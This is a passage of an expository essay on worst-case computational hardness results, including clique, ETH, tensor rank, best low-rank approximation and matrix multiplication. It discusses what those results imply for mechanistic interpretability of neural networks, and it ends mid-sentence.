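# Worst-case intractability results and what they imply for mechanistic explanation of models

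## What a hardness result says, and what explaining a model involves

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does from its weights, the numbers it computes between input and output, and the components that pass those numbers along. Computational complexity theory classifies problems by how much time any method needs to solve them. It applies to interpretability because finding an explanation often means solving a search problem, such as finding the smallest part of the network that produces a behaviour, or a checking problem, such as confirming that a description fits on every input. Researchers have proved that many of these problems are hard, in a technical sense narrower than the everyday one.

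### The clique problem and the classes around it

A graph is a set of points (vertices) with links between some pairs of them. The clique problem is to decide, for a graph and a number k, whether some k vertices are all linked to one another. One graph together with one value of k is an instance of the problem. The obvious method is to check every set of k vertices for a missing link. Checking one set of ten takes 45 look-ups, but a graph with 1,000 vertices has about 2.6 × 10^23 sets of ten.

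A method runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than n^c, where n is the size of the instance and c is a constant. The class P contains the yes/no problems that have such a method. Exhaustive search for cliques does not run in polynomial time, because k is part of the input and the exponent grows with it. Clique is in NP, the class of problems whose yes-answers have a proof that can be checked quickly. For Clique, the proof is the clique itself. The opposite question, whether a graph has no clique of size k, is in coNP. A single clique is enough to refute a wrong "yes", but nobody knows a comparably short proof that no clique exists. Questions of the form "does this hold on every input?" are also coNP questions.

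Σp2 is one level above NP and coNP. It includes the problem of deciding whether one can delete m vertices from a graph so that no clique of size k remains. Even if someone supplies the m vertices, checking them means solving a coNP problem. #P contains counting problems, such as how many cliques of size k a graph has, and these appear to be harder still. Toda proved that the entire polynomial hierarchy, whose lowest levels include NP, coNP and Σp2, reduces to #P (see Fortnow and Gasarch's 2026 blog post *VP ≠ VNP*).

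A reduction is a fast translation of one problem's instances into another's that preserves the answers. The usual starting point is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether each variable can be set to true or false so that every clause, such as "x or not-y or z", holds. The translation to clique turns a formula with m clauses into a graph with one vertex for each of the 3m entries. It links two vertices if they come from different clauses and do not contradict each other, as x and not-x would. A clique of size m then picks one entry from each clause, and making all those entries true satisfies the formula. Conversely, any satisfying choice yields a clique of size m. A fast method for clique would therefore give a fast method for 3-SAT, and through 3-SAT for everything in NP, because Cook and Levin proved in the early 1970s that every NP problem reduces to satisfiability. A problem is NP-hard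 if every NP problem reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP, as clique does.

When finding the best solution is hard, one option is to use an approximation algorithm, which returns a solution within a known factor of the best one. For the travelling salesman problem with distances that obey the triangle inequality, Christofides and Serdyukov independently found a polynomial-time method in 1976 whose tour is at most 1.5 times the shortest. *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) recounts that some people suspected 1.5 was optimal until a 2020 result lowered it by 1/10^36. Approximation can also be hard. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that touches every link in a graph. For graphs in which no vertex has more than three links, a polynomial-time method that always came within a fixed factor below 145/144 of the smallest cover would prove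 P = NP (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026, *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book*).

Another way is to hope that some quantity stays small. A search for a vertex cover of size k can pick any link that isn't yet covered and try each of its two ends, since one of them must be in the cover. Repeating this for k choices creates at most 2^k branches, about a thousand for k = 10. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, compares this method with enumeration for clique, which takes about n^k steps. Vertex cover is fixed-parameter tractable, meaning that some method solves it in time F(k)·n^c, where c is constant, so the rapid growth depends only on k. Researchers believe that clique has no such method, and a problem is W[1]-hard if clique reduces to it by a translation that keeps a small parameter small.

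The two problems differ in this way even though they are almost the same. A set of k vertices is a clique exactly when the other n − k vertices cover every missing link. But when k is small, n − k is large, so an algorithm that is fast only for small covers doesn't help find small cliques. Anyone who claims that an interpretability problem is tractable "for small circuits" or "for shallow networks" therefore has to specify the parameter.

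### Worst case, average case and smoothed difficulty

All of these notions concern the worst case. A method counts as correct only if it is right on every instance, and its running time is the time it takes on the slowest instance of each size.

Average-case analysis draws the instance at random instead. Suppose a coin toss decides each possible link among 1,000 vertices, and the problem is to determine whether the graph has a clique of size 30. The largest clique in such a graph usually has about 15 vertices, so a program that prints "no" without reading the graph is almost never wrong. The same program is useless on the graphs that the 3-SAT translation produces. Random instances are not always easy, though. Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch *Transformation* explains that online encryption depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Those numbers are products of randomly chosen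 primes.

Smoothed analysis combines worst-case and average-case analysis. An adversary picks any instance, random noise alters it slightly (say, by flipping each link with probability 1 in 100), and the method has to be fast on nearly all the altered versions. If it is, a little noise almost always turns a hard instance into an easy one. This is a natural model for arrays of real numbers, such as a network's weights, but whether training behaves like this kind of noise is an empirical question.

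### The assumptions in December 2026

The proof that clique is NP-hard is a translation between problems, and it holds whether or not P equals NP. Only the further conclusion that no polynomial-time method for clique exists requires P ≠ NP. Quanta Magazine still described whether P equals NP as an open question on 3 December 2026.

Most researchers believe P ≠ NP. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) give two reasons for this belief, neither of which is a proof. One is the long failure to find a fast method for satisfiability. They give more weight to the other, the Cook-Levin theorem, which implies that such a method would lead to a fast method for every problem in NP.

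In late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Both proofs are written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They show that the permanent of an n × n matrix has no algebraic circuits of polynomial size. An algebraic circuit is a scheme of additions and multiplications, unrelated to the circuits that interpretability researchers look for in networks. The permanent is the sum, over every way of picking one entry from each row and column, of the product of the picked entries. The determinant adds up the same products with plus and minus signs, but it does have circuits of polynomial size. VP consists of the families of polynomials, of moderate degree and with moderately many variables, that have algebraic circuits of polynomial size. VNP consists of sums of exponentially many values of such polynomials, and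 it contains the permanent. Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound on circuit size of 2 to the power of a constant times (log n)^(4/3). *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3 and that the best known upper bound is about 2^n.

This does not settle P versus NP, because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary computation. Fortnow and Gasarch illustrate the difference with two problems. Deciding whether a simple logical formula can ever be true is NP-complete, but deciding whether an algebraic circuit of the VP kind computes anything other than zero is easy with randomness, by substituting random numbers and checking whether the result is zero. They consider P versus NP "far out of reach for man or machine".

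*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two other assumptions that autumn, using an algorithm discovered by Anthropic's model Claude. The 3SUM hypothesis held that finding three numbers in a list of n that sum to zero takes essentially n² steps, and the all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) hypothesis held that computing all the distances in a network of n points takes essentially n³. The algorithm lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, the 3SUM saving is about one per cent. The result doesn't affect NP-hardness, which concerns whether a problem can be solved in polynomial time at all, because both problems were already known to be in P and the hypotheses concerned only which polynomial was right. The evidence for these hypotheses was also weaker from the start than the evidence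 that NP-hard problems are intractable. Fortnow and Gasarch count some 15 to 20 problems equivalent to each, with no theorem like Cook and Levin's to tie them to a whole class.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) stated that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. In October 2026 OpenAI, and then Anthropic independently, refuted it by finding algorithms whose running time has an exponent of order n·log log n/√(log n), which grows slightly more slowly than n. That running time is still far above any polynomial, so the conjecture that P ≠ NP is unaffected. The speed-up also doesn't extend to every problem in NP. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, point out that it doesn't improve on known algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT uses too many variables.

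Many finer bounds did lose their support, including the claim that no method for finding k-cliques can bring the exponent of n substantially below k. These claims may still be true, but the old argument for them no longer works. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose replacing ETH with an older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out running times of 2^(L^(1−ε)) for formulas of length L and any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with it, and many of the old bounds survive under it with slightly smaller exponents. ETH also implied that clique is not fixed-parameter tractable, which specialists write as FPT ≠ W[1]. Molter now assumes this directly and recovers a number of the lost bounds from it. A proof that a problem about networks is W[1]-hard is again a translation and needs no assumption, but concluding that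 the problem has no fixed-parameter method requires FPT ≠ W[1], which nobody has proved or refuted.

*Open No More* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model proved the unique games conjecture, which states that a certain constraint problem is NP-hard to approximate. The many approximation bounds that depended on the conjecture therefore now hold as long as P ≠ NP.

### What there is to explain in a network

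A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is the simplest modern neural network. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, computes Wx + b from a matrix of weights W and a list of offsets b, and applies a simple non-linear function to each entry z of the result, often max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers this produces are the layer's activations, which change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Transformers, the networks used in current language models, alternate MLPs with attention layers, which move information between positions in a text.

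A simple example of an explanation uses an MLP that takes one number x and has three hidden units with activations max(0, x), max(0, −x) and max(0, x − 1). The output adds the first two activations and gives the third a weight of zero, so the network computes the absolute value of x. Its features, the properties of the input that its activations represent, are how far x is above zero and how far it is below zero. Each feature has its own unit here. In trained networks, a feature more often corresponds to a direction, a weighted combination of many units, and finding those directions is a large part of explaining the network.

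A circuit is a subset of components that someone proposes as responsible for a behaviour. In the toy network, the units max(0, x) and max(0, −x) form a circuit that is globally faithful, meaning it gives the same output as the full network on every input. The unit max(0, x) alone is only locally faithful, on non-negative inputs. An experimenter who tested only positive numbers would find no errors in this smaller circuit.

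People want a mechanistic explanation to be short, as "It computes the absolute value" is. They also want it to predict the output on inputs nobody has tried, such as 7 for −7. And they want it to tell them how to change the network's behavior. Holding the activation max(0, −x) at zero, which researchers call patching, will make the network output 0 for every negative number and leave its other outputs unchanged.

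Each of these demands becomes a formal problem once the network is too large to read. Finding a short description means minimising something, such as the number of components in a circuit or the number of simple terms that add up to an array of weights. Tensor rank is the smallest possible number of such terms. Checking that a prediction holds for all inputs has the coNP form, and deciding whether some small circuit agrees with the model on every input has the Σp2 form.

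### One network is one instance

A trained network and one yes/no question about it make up a single instance of a problem. We can learn almost nothing about a single instance from worst-case theory, because one of two trivial programs, "print yes" or "print no", solves it, even if nobody knows which. A hardness theorem applies to methods that must handle all instances, however large. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time method for an NP-hard problem fails on infinitely many instances, because we could fix a finite number of failures by adding a table of answers. But the failures may be rare, and they need not include any network that anyone has trained.

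The refutation of ETH illustrates the same gap for a positive result. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own parameter choices that the version of the new algorithm with the best bound is exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in the memory of any computer. Engineers meanwhile solve many large formulas with conflict-driven clause learning, which records why an attempt failed to avoid repeating the mistake. This technique has no polynomial worst-case guarantee, but Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, predict that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat it in practice.

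Hardness theorems limit what tools can guarantee. If finding the smallest faithful circuit in a network is NP-hard, then unless P = NP, any software for the task must be slow on some networks, wrong on some, or limited to a special class. Applying this limit to the networks people actually train requires a further argument that training tends to produce hard instances or that someone could plant them on purpose. A safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) may have to consider deliberate planting. Reductions alone don't provide the further argument, because their weights are set by hand to encode a formula, much as the graph above encoded clauses, and gradient descent doesn't build networks that way. Anyone who replies that real networks have structure still needs to identify that structure and show that it makes the problem easy.

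## Why tensor rank is hard to compute

A matrix has two indices, a row and a column. A 3-tensor has three, so its entries t_ijk fill a box, and fixing one index picks out a matrix called a slice. The simplest non-zero tensors have rank one, which means their entries are products u_i · v_j · w_k of numbers from three lists u, v and w. A rank-one tensor with 100 positions along each side has a million entries, all determined by 300 numbers. The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of rank-one tensors that add up to it. Lim (2021), in *Tensors in computations*, describes the same idea for functions, where a rank-one function of x, y and z is a product of one function of x, one of y and one of z. For someone trying to explain an array of weights, the rank is the length of its shortest exact description as a sum of rank-one tensors.

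Matrix rank is defined the same way, with two lists instead of three, and it is easy to compute. Gaussian elimination subtracts multiples of rows from one another until the remaining non-zero rows are independent. The rank is the number of those rows, and finding it takes about n³ steps for an n × n matrix.

Part of row reduction carries over from matrices to tensors. Adding a multiple of one slice to another doesn't change a tensor's rank, and neither does deleting a slice that is a combination of the others. Swernofsky (2018), in *Tensor Rank is Hard to Approximate*, gives two reasons why these steps don't compute the rank. First, the remaining slices are matrices that may have rank above one, so counting them isn't enough. Second, choosing which multiples to subtract is NP-hard.

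### A 2 × 2 × 2 example

A tensor has two slices, I = [1 0; 0 1] and M = [0 1; c 0], where the semicolon separates the rows and c is a number we can choose. For any c, the tensor can be written as a sum of three rank-one terms, because both slices are combinations of the rank-one matrices E = [1 0; 0 0], F = [0 0; 0 1] and R = [1 1; c c]. The combinations are I = E + F and M = R − E − cF.

If two terms are enough, there are rank-one matrices P and Q with I = P + Q (after rescaling) and M = sP + tQ for some numbers s and t. Two rank-one matrices that add up to the identity must satisfy P² = P, Q² = Q and PQ = QP = 0, so M² = s²P + t²Q. Multiplying M by itself also gives M² = cI = cP + cQ, so s² = t² = c. Since M is not a multiple of I, s and t differ, so t = −s and s isn't zero. Two terms are therefore enough exactly when c has a non-zero square root.

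For c = 1 the rank is 2, with P = ½[1 1; 1 1] and Q = ½[1 −1; −1 1]. For c = 0 it is 3. For c = 2 it is 2 over the real numbers and 3 over the rational numbers, because √2 is irrational. For c = −1 it is 3 over the real numbers and 2 over the complex numbers. Matrix rank never depends on the number system like this. *Most Tensor Problems are NP-Hard* (Hillar and Lim, 2013) constructs another 2 × 2 × 2 tensor from √2 whose rank is lower over the real numbers than over the rational numbers, and proves this with computer algebra.

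In this example, finding the rank came down to solving the equation s² = c. Larger tensors can encode whole systems of equations.

### Håstad's reduction from satisfiability

Johan Håstad proved in 1990 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a tensor of rational numbers has rank at most r. His proof converts each 3-SAT formula into a tensor. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the tensor has dimensions (n + 2m + 2) × 3n × (3n + m), and its rank is at most 4n + 2m exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a 902 × 300 × 700 tensor, which has rank at most 1,200 exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

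Swernofsky's version is smaller and shows the idea more clearly. It relies on the lemma that if some slices of a tensor have rank one and are linearly independent, then some shortest decomposition uses all of them. The only choice left is how much of each slice to subtract from the rest of the tensor, which in this construction is a single matrix with unknown entries. The tensor's rank is therefore the number of those rank-one slices plus the smallest rank the matrix can have.

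Each variable gets two columns of the matrix. The pair (1, 0) stands for "x" and (1, 1) for "not-x". For the formula "(x or y) and (not-x or not-y)" the matrix is:

| Row | x, first column | x, second column | y, first column | y, second column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| variable x | 1 | a₁ | 0 | 0 |
| variable y | 0 | 0 | 1 | a₂ |
| x or y | 1 − b₁ | 0 | b₁ | 0 |
| not-x or not-y | 1 − b₂ | 1 − b₂ | b₂ | b₂ |

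The two variable rows are always independent, so the matrix has rank at least 2. It has rank exactly 2 if both clause rows are combinations of the variable rows. A clause row mixes the clause's two entries in the proportions 1 − b and b, which can't both be zero, so at least one entry must match the row of its variable. The value a₁ = 0 matches "x", a₁ = 1 matches "not-x", and any other value matches neither. Setting a₁ = 0, a₂ = 1, b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 1 gives rank 2 and corresponds to making x true and y false. Four slices, one per variable and one per clause, each add 1 to the rank, so this tensor has rank 2 + 4 = 6.

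If no assignment satisfies the formula, at least one clause row is always left over, so the rank is higher. Clauses with three entries need two slices each instead of one, but the argument is the same. A 3-SAT formula therefore gives a tensor of rank 2n + 2m if it is satisfiable, and higher rank if it isn't.

Håstad stated his theorem for fractions and for finite number systems. Hillar and Lim observed that his proof also works for the real and complex numbers, because it uses only the ordinary rules for adding, multiplying and dividing. This needed checking because a tensor's rank can fall when the number system grows, as it did above for c = 2.

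### Approximating the rank

Swernofsky used the two-entry construction to show that even approximating the rank is hard if the approximation must be sufficiently close. A fast algorithm can decide whether all the clauses of a two-entry formula can be satisfied at once, but finding the smallest possible number of clauses that fail is NP-hard. If every variable occurs in exactly three clauses, each clause that must fail adds exactly one to the tensor's rank, so the rank is 2n + m plus the smallest possible number of failed clauses.

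Berman and Karpinski had proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas where some assignment leaves only about 4 in 792 clauses unsatisfied from formulas where every assignment leaves at least about 5 in 792 unsatisfied. A formula with 792 clauses has 528 variables, and the two cases correspond to tensor ranks of 1,852 and 1,853. So approximating tensor rank within any factor below 1 + 1/1852 is NP-hard. Bläser and colleagues independently proved such a bound without working out the constant. An earlier result in *Relative Error Tensor Low Rank Approximation* (Song, Woodruff and Zhong, 2017) assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, whereas Swernofsky's assumes only P ≠ NP.

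A factor of 1 + 1/1852 is a difference of about 0.05 per cent. Someone reading a decomposition of a network's weights would have little reason to care whether it had 1,852 terms or 1,853.

Proving hardness of approximation within a constant factor such as 2 would matter much more, but as of 2018 nobody had done so, and nobody had a non-trivial approximation method either. Swernofsky sketches an obstacle to stronger bounds. A rank-one n × n × n tensor has about 3n free numbers and a general one has n³, so some tensors must have rank at least n²/3. Yet the explicit tensors that researchers could construct had rank only proportional to n. A reduction that proved hardness for a factor above 3 would probably produce explicit tensors of rank above 3n, which are difficult to find.

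### Rank is as hard as solving equations

Over a finite field, deciding whether a tensor has rank at most r is in NP, because a decomposition into at most r terms is a proof that can be checked by adding them up. Over the reals, the terms may contain irrational numbers, so it isn't clear that a short proof always exists.

*The Complexity of Tensor Rank* (Schaefer and Stefankovič, 2016) shows that deciding whether a tensor has rank at most r over a field (a number system with division) is exactly as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a solution in that field. The rank problem is clearly no harder, because a decomposition into r terms is a solution to a system with one cubic equation per entry of the tensor.

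For the other direction, they break the polynomials into steps of the form c = a + b or c = ab and turn each step into a 3 × 3 block. The block for multiplication is [1 0 c; 0 1 a; −1 b 0]. Its determinant is c − ab, so its rank is 2 if c = ab and 3 otherwise. They place the blocks along the diagonal of a large matrix and add auxiliary entries so that the coefficients of each unknown form a matrix of rank one. These coefficient matrices become slices of a tensor, and the constants form one more slice. Håstad's lemma then implies that the tensor has rank at most 2m + n, for m steps and n unknowns, exactly when some choice of values gives every block rank 2.

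One worked example is the equation x² = 2, written as u = xy, y = x and u = 2. These three equations give a 9 × 9 × 10 tensor, which has rank 15 over the real numbers and at least 16 over the rational numbers.

The difficulty of computing rank therefore depends heavily on which numbers are allowed. Over the complex numbers, it lies between NP and Σp2, assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Over the reals, the best general upper bound is PSPACE, the class of problems solvable in polynomial memory. Over the rational numbers, nobody knows whether any algorithm can compute it. Shitov (2016), in *How hard is the tensor rank?*, extended the equivalence to the integers. No algorithm can decide whether polynomial equations have integer solutions, so no algorithm can compute rank over the integers.

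Exact solutions can also be enormous. If we start with 2 and square it 30 times, we need only 30 short equations, but the result has about a billion binary digits. This difficulty applies to exact decomposition. Researchers who decompose rounded weights usually solve a different problem, in which they accept a small error.

### Other tensor problems and the symmetric case

Hillar and Lim went through the standard tasks of linear algebra and asked what happens to each with three indices. Linear algebra solves the matrix versions in polynomial time. A selection from their 2013 results:

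| Problem, over the reals | General 3-tensors | Symmetric 3-tensors |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | NP-hard | conjectured NP-hard |
| Is a given number an eigenvalue? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Is a given number a singular value? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Spectral norm | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Best rank-one approximation | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Number of eigenvectors | #P-hard | not listed |
| Is the hyperdeterminant zero? | conjectured NP-hard | not listed |

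An eigenvector of a tensor, with eigenvalue λ, is a non-zero list x for which the sum of t_ijk · x_i · x_j over all i and j equals λx_k for every k. When λ = 0, this is a system of quadratic equations, and Hillar and Lim use it to encode the problem of colouring a graph's vertices with three colours so that linked vertices have different colours. They represent the colours by the three complex cube roots of 1. Two such roots a and b are different exactly when a² + ab + b² = 0, so each link needs only one equation. After they split the complex numbers into real and imaginary parts and add padding, a graph with four vertices becomes 35 equations in 35 unknowns. Schaefer and Stefankovič later showed that the zero-eigenvalue problem is also as hard as solving polynomial equations over the reals, and repaired a faulty step in Hillar and Lim's sketch of that result.

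The spectral norm is the largest value of the sum of t_ijk · x_i · y_j · z_k over lists x, y and z of length one. For a matrix, it is the largest singular value. The proof that it is hard to compute for tensors starts from a result about cliques that Motzkin and Straus proved in 1965. If you spread a total weight of 1 over the vertices of a graph, and for each link add twice the product of the weights at its two ends, the largest possible total is 1 − 1/ω, where ω is the size of the largest clique. In a triangle, weights of 1/3 give 2 × 3 × 1/9 = 2/3. For each number l, Hillar and Lim build a tensor whose spectral norm is 1 if l = ω, above 1 if l is smaller, and below 1 if l is larger. A fast method for computing the norm would therefore find ω by trying each l in turn.

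The hyperdeterminant generalises the determinant and is a polynomial in a tensor's entries that is zero when the tensor has a singular value of zero. Hillar and Lim conjectured but did not prove that testing whether it is zero is hard. They proved hardness for a different generalisation of the determinant, the combinatorial hyperdeterminant, on tensors with four indices.

A symmetric tensor keeps the same entries when its indices are reordered, so t_ijk = t_jik = t_kji and so on. Symmetry simplifies the search for the best rank-one approximation, because a theorem of Banach guarantees that some best choice uses the same list three times, but the problem is still NP-hard. Symmetric rank allows only terms with three equal lists. Hillar and Lim conjectured that it is also NP-hard to compute, and Shitov proved their conjecture.

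### Matrix multiplication

Mathematicians can still work out the rank of particular tensors, and the family they have studied most comes from matrix multiplication. When a 2 × 2 matrix A is multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix B, each entry of the result C is a sum of two products, such as c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁, which makes eight products in all. The corresponding tensor is 4 × 4 × 4 and has a 1 wherever an entry of A times an entry of B contributes to an entry of C. Each rank-one term in a decomposition of this tensor represents one multiplication, of a linear combination of A's entries by a linear combination of B's entries, whose result is added to the entries of C with fixed coefficients. The rank is therefore the smallest number of such multiplications needed to compute C.

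In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to use seven:

- p₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- p₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
- p₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- p₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- p₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
- p₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

The result is c₁₁ = p₁ + p₄ − p₅ + p₇, c₁₂ = p₃ + p₅, c₂₁ = p₂ + p₄ and c₂₂ = p₁ − p₂ + p₃ + p₆. In c₁₂, for example, the a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel, leaving a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂.

The formulas still work if the entries are matrices, so one can cut large matrices into four blocks each, apply the formulas to the blocks, and repeat within each block. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, ten rounds take 7¹⁰ multiplications, about 282 million, against 8¹⁰, about 1.07 billion, for the ordinary method. For n × n matrices, the number of multiplications grows as n^2.81.

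The matrix multiplication exponent is the smallest exponent that any method can reach, and the rank of the n × n multiplication tensor grows with the same exponent. Decades of work had lowered the upper bound to about 2.371 by 2024, and many researchers expected the exponent to be 2. An OpenAI model proved in autumn 2026 that the exponent is 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that the upper bound came out in October and the matching lower bound on 24 November. Several mathematicians have re-proved the upper bound, and Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, gives an explicit algorithm for it. The lower bound is proved by contradiction. A method that beat 9/4 would let one repeatedly compress networks of small tensors that test whether the words in a list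 are all different, until the networks were smaller than a separate theorem allows. The proof of the exponent is formalised in Lean, and Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports an independent rebuild of that proof, which passed two checkers.

The new theorem still doesn't settle the exact ranks of small members of the family. It proves that at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications are needed for every n ≥ 2, which gives a lower bound of 6 for 3 × 3 matrices. Swernofsky's 2018 paper already gave a range of 19 to 23 for that rank. Trying every set of 22 products with coefficients −1, 0 and 1 would mean checking 3^594 candidates, a number with 284 digits.

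Tensor rank can be NP-hard to compute even if we know how it grows in one family, because that family has only one tensor for each n. Håstad's reduction needs a different tensor for every formula. The arguments about matrix multiplication depend on how its three indices fit together, so they don't help with a tensor that encodes a formula's clauses.

Restricting the shape of the tensor might also make rank easier to compute. The reductions above use more slices as the formula grows, so they don't cover tensors with a small, fixed number of slices. According to *An efficient uniqueness theorem for overcomplete tensor decomposition* (2024), it seems to be unknown whether computing rank is NP-hard for tensors with only three or four slices.

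## Why the best low-rank approximation can be hard to find or fail to exist

It is more realistic to look for the r rank-one terms whose sum comes closest to an array of trained weights than for a few terms that sum to it exactly, which nobody expects to exist. The distance between two arrays here is the square root of the sum of squared differences between their entries.

For matrices, standard software finds the best low-rank approximation with the singular value decomposition. This writes a matrix as a sum of terms σᵢ · uᵢ · vᵢ, where the singular values σᵢ are positive and decreasing. The lists uᵢ have length one and are perpendicular to one another, and so are the lists vᵢ. The first r terms add up to the closest matrix of rank at most r (the Eckart-Young theorem), and the squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values. If the singular values are 5, 3 and 1, the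 best rank-one approximation has error √10, or about 3.2, and the best rank-two approximation has error 1. The computation takes on the order of n₁ · n₂² steps for an n₁ × n₂ matrix with n₂ ≤ n₁ (Friedland and Tammali, 2014, *Low-rank approximation of tensors*).

No such theorem holds for tensors with three indices. A closest tensor of rank at most r may not exist, and even when one does, finding it can be NP-hard.

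### A tensor with no closest rank-two tensor

Write a⊗b⊗c for the rank-one tensor with entries aᵢ · bⱼ · cₖ, and let x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1). An example from Hillar and Lim is then

A = x⊗x⊗y + x⊗y⊗x + y⊗x⊗x.

The slices of A are [0 1; 1 0] and [1 0; 0 0]. Swapping the two columns in each slice gives the c = 0 tensor from the previous section, so A has rank 3.

Now choose a number n and add just two rank-one terms, x⊗x⊗(y − nx) and n(x + y/n)⊗(x + y/n)⊗x. Multiplying out the second term gives

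n·x⊗x⊗x + x⊗y⊗x + y⊗x⊗x + (1/n)·y⊗y⊗x.

The first term cancels n·x⊗x⊗x and adds the missing x⊗x⊗y, so the sum is A + (1/n)·y⊗y⊗x. This differs from A by 1/n in a single entry.

| n | Size of first term | Size of second term | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 10.05 | 10.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100.005 | 100.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1,000.0005 | 1,000.001 | 0.001 |

Rank-2 approximations of A can have arbitrarily small error but never zero, because A has rank 3, so there is no best one.

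Calculus gives another way to see this, which de Silva and Lim credit to Landsberg in *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem*. Let f(t) = (x + ty)⊗(x + ty)⊗(x + ty). By the product rule, the derivative of f at t = 0 is A, with one term for each factor. This derivative is also the limit, as t approaches 0, of (f(t) − f(0))/t, which has only two terms for every non-zero t.

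The border rank of a tensor is the smallest r for which tensors of rank at most r come arbitrarily close to it. Rank and border rank are always equal for matrices, but the tensor A has rank 3 and border rank 2. In 1979, Bini, Capovani, Lotti and Romani published the first explicit example of a tensor whose rank exceeds its border rank, a rank-6 tensor that is the limit of a sequence of rank-5 tensors.

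The growing terms in the table are unavoidable. Suppose tensors of rank at most r converge to a tensor of higher rank, and write each as a sum of r terms, where each term is a coefficient times a product of lists of norm one. If the coefficients stayed bounded, some subsequence of the coefficients and lists would converge, and their limits would give a decomposition of the limit tensor into r terms, contradicting its higher rank. A single coefficient can't grow alone, because the sum would grow with it. At least two terms must therefore grow without bound and cancel.

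### How common the failure is

De Silva and Lim show that tensors like A exist in every box with three or more indices and all sides at least 2. For every r from 2 up to the shortest side, such a box contains a tensor of rank r + 1 that has no best rank-r approximation, however distance is measured. The gap between rank and border rank can also be large. In a big enough box, a sequence of rank-20 tensors can converge to a tensor of rank 30.

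Their most striking result is that no real 2 × 2 × 2 tensor of rank 3 has a best rank-two approximation. The determinant of a combination s·A₁ + t·A₂ of the two slices is a quadratic expression in s and t, and its discriminant Δ decides the rank in most cases. The rank is at most 2 if Δ is positive and 3 if Δ is negative. For the slices [1 0; 0 1] and [0 1; c 0] from the previous section, Δ = 4c. With c = −1 the tensor has rank 3 and isn't a limit of rank-two tensors, because every rank-two tensor is more than a distance of 1 away. Rank-two tensors that approach the tensor with slices [0 0; 0 1] and [0 1; −1 0] get arbitrarily close to that minimum distance, but none attains it.

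Small changes to the entries leave a negative Δ negative, so a random 2 × 2 × 2 tensor has a positive probability of having no best rank-two approximation. Larger tensors without a best rank-two approximation also fill a region of positive volume, and a little noise doesn't move a tensor out of the middle of such a region. The theorem gives no estimate of the region's size and doesn't show whether the weights of trained networks tend to lie there.

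De Silva and Lim argue that when no best approximation exists, settling for a good one does not solve the problem, partly because it is unclear what an "approximate solution" approximates when there is no solution, and partly because the computation is unstable. I think the first objection is weak if the purpose is to compress data, since an error of 0.01 is useful whether or not 0.001 is also possible, but much stronger if someone wants to interpret the terms. In the example, each term resembles A less as the fit improves. For n = 100, both terms consist almost entirely of the entry at position (1, 1, 1), where A is zero, and changing either term by 1 per cent changes the sum by about 1, as much as A's largest entry.

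### Why the best rank-one approximation is NP-hard

With a single term nothing can cancel, so a best rank-one approximation always exists. To find it, take lists u, v and w of length one and a coefficient σ, and let A(u, v, w) be the sum of t_ijk · uᵢ · vⱼ · wₖ. The squared error of σ·u⊗v⊗w is

‖A‖² − 2σ·A(u, v, w) + σ²,

where ‖A‖² is the sum of A's squared entries. The best coefficient is σ = A(u, v, w), which leaves an error of ‖A‖² − A(u, v, w)². Minimising the error therefore means maximising A(u, v, w), and the largest possible value is the spectral norm. Anyone who could find the best rank-one approximation quickly could read the spectral norm off its size.

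As the previous section explained, Hillar and Lim build a tensor from a graph and a number l, and its spectral norm is 1 exactly when l is the size ω of the largest clique. They get this tensor by making the Motzkin-Straus expression linear in three separate lists:

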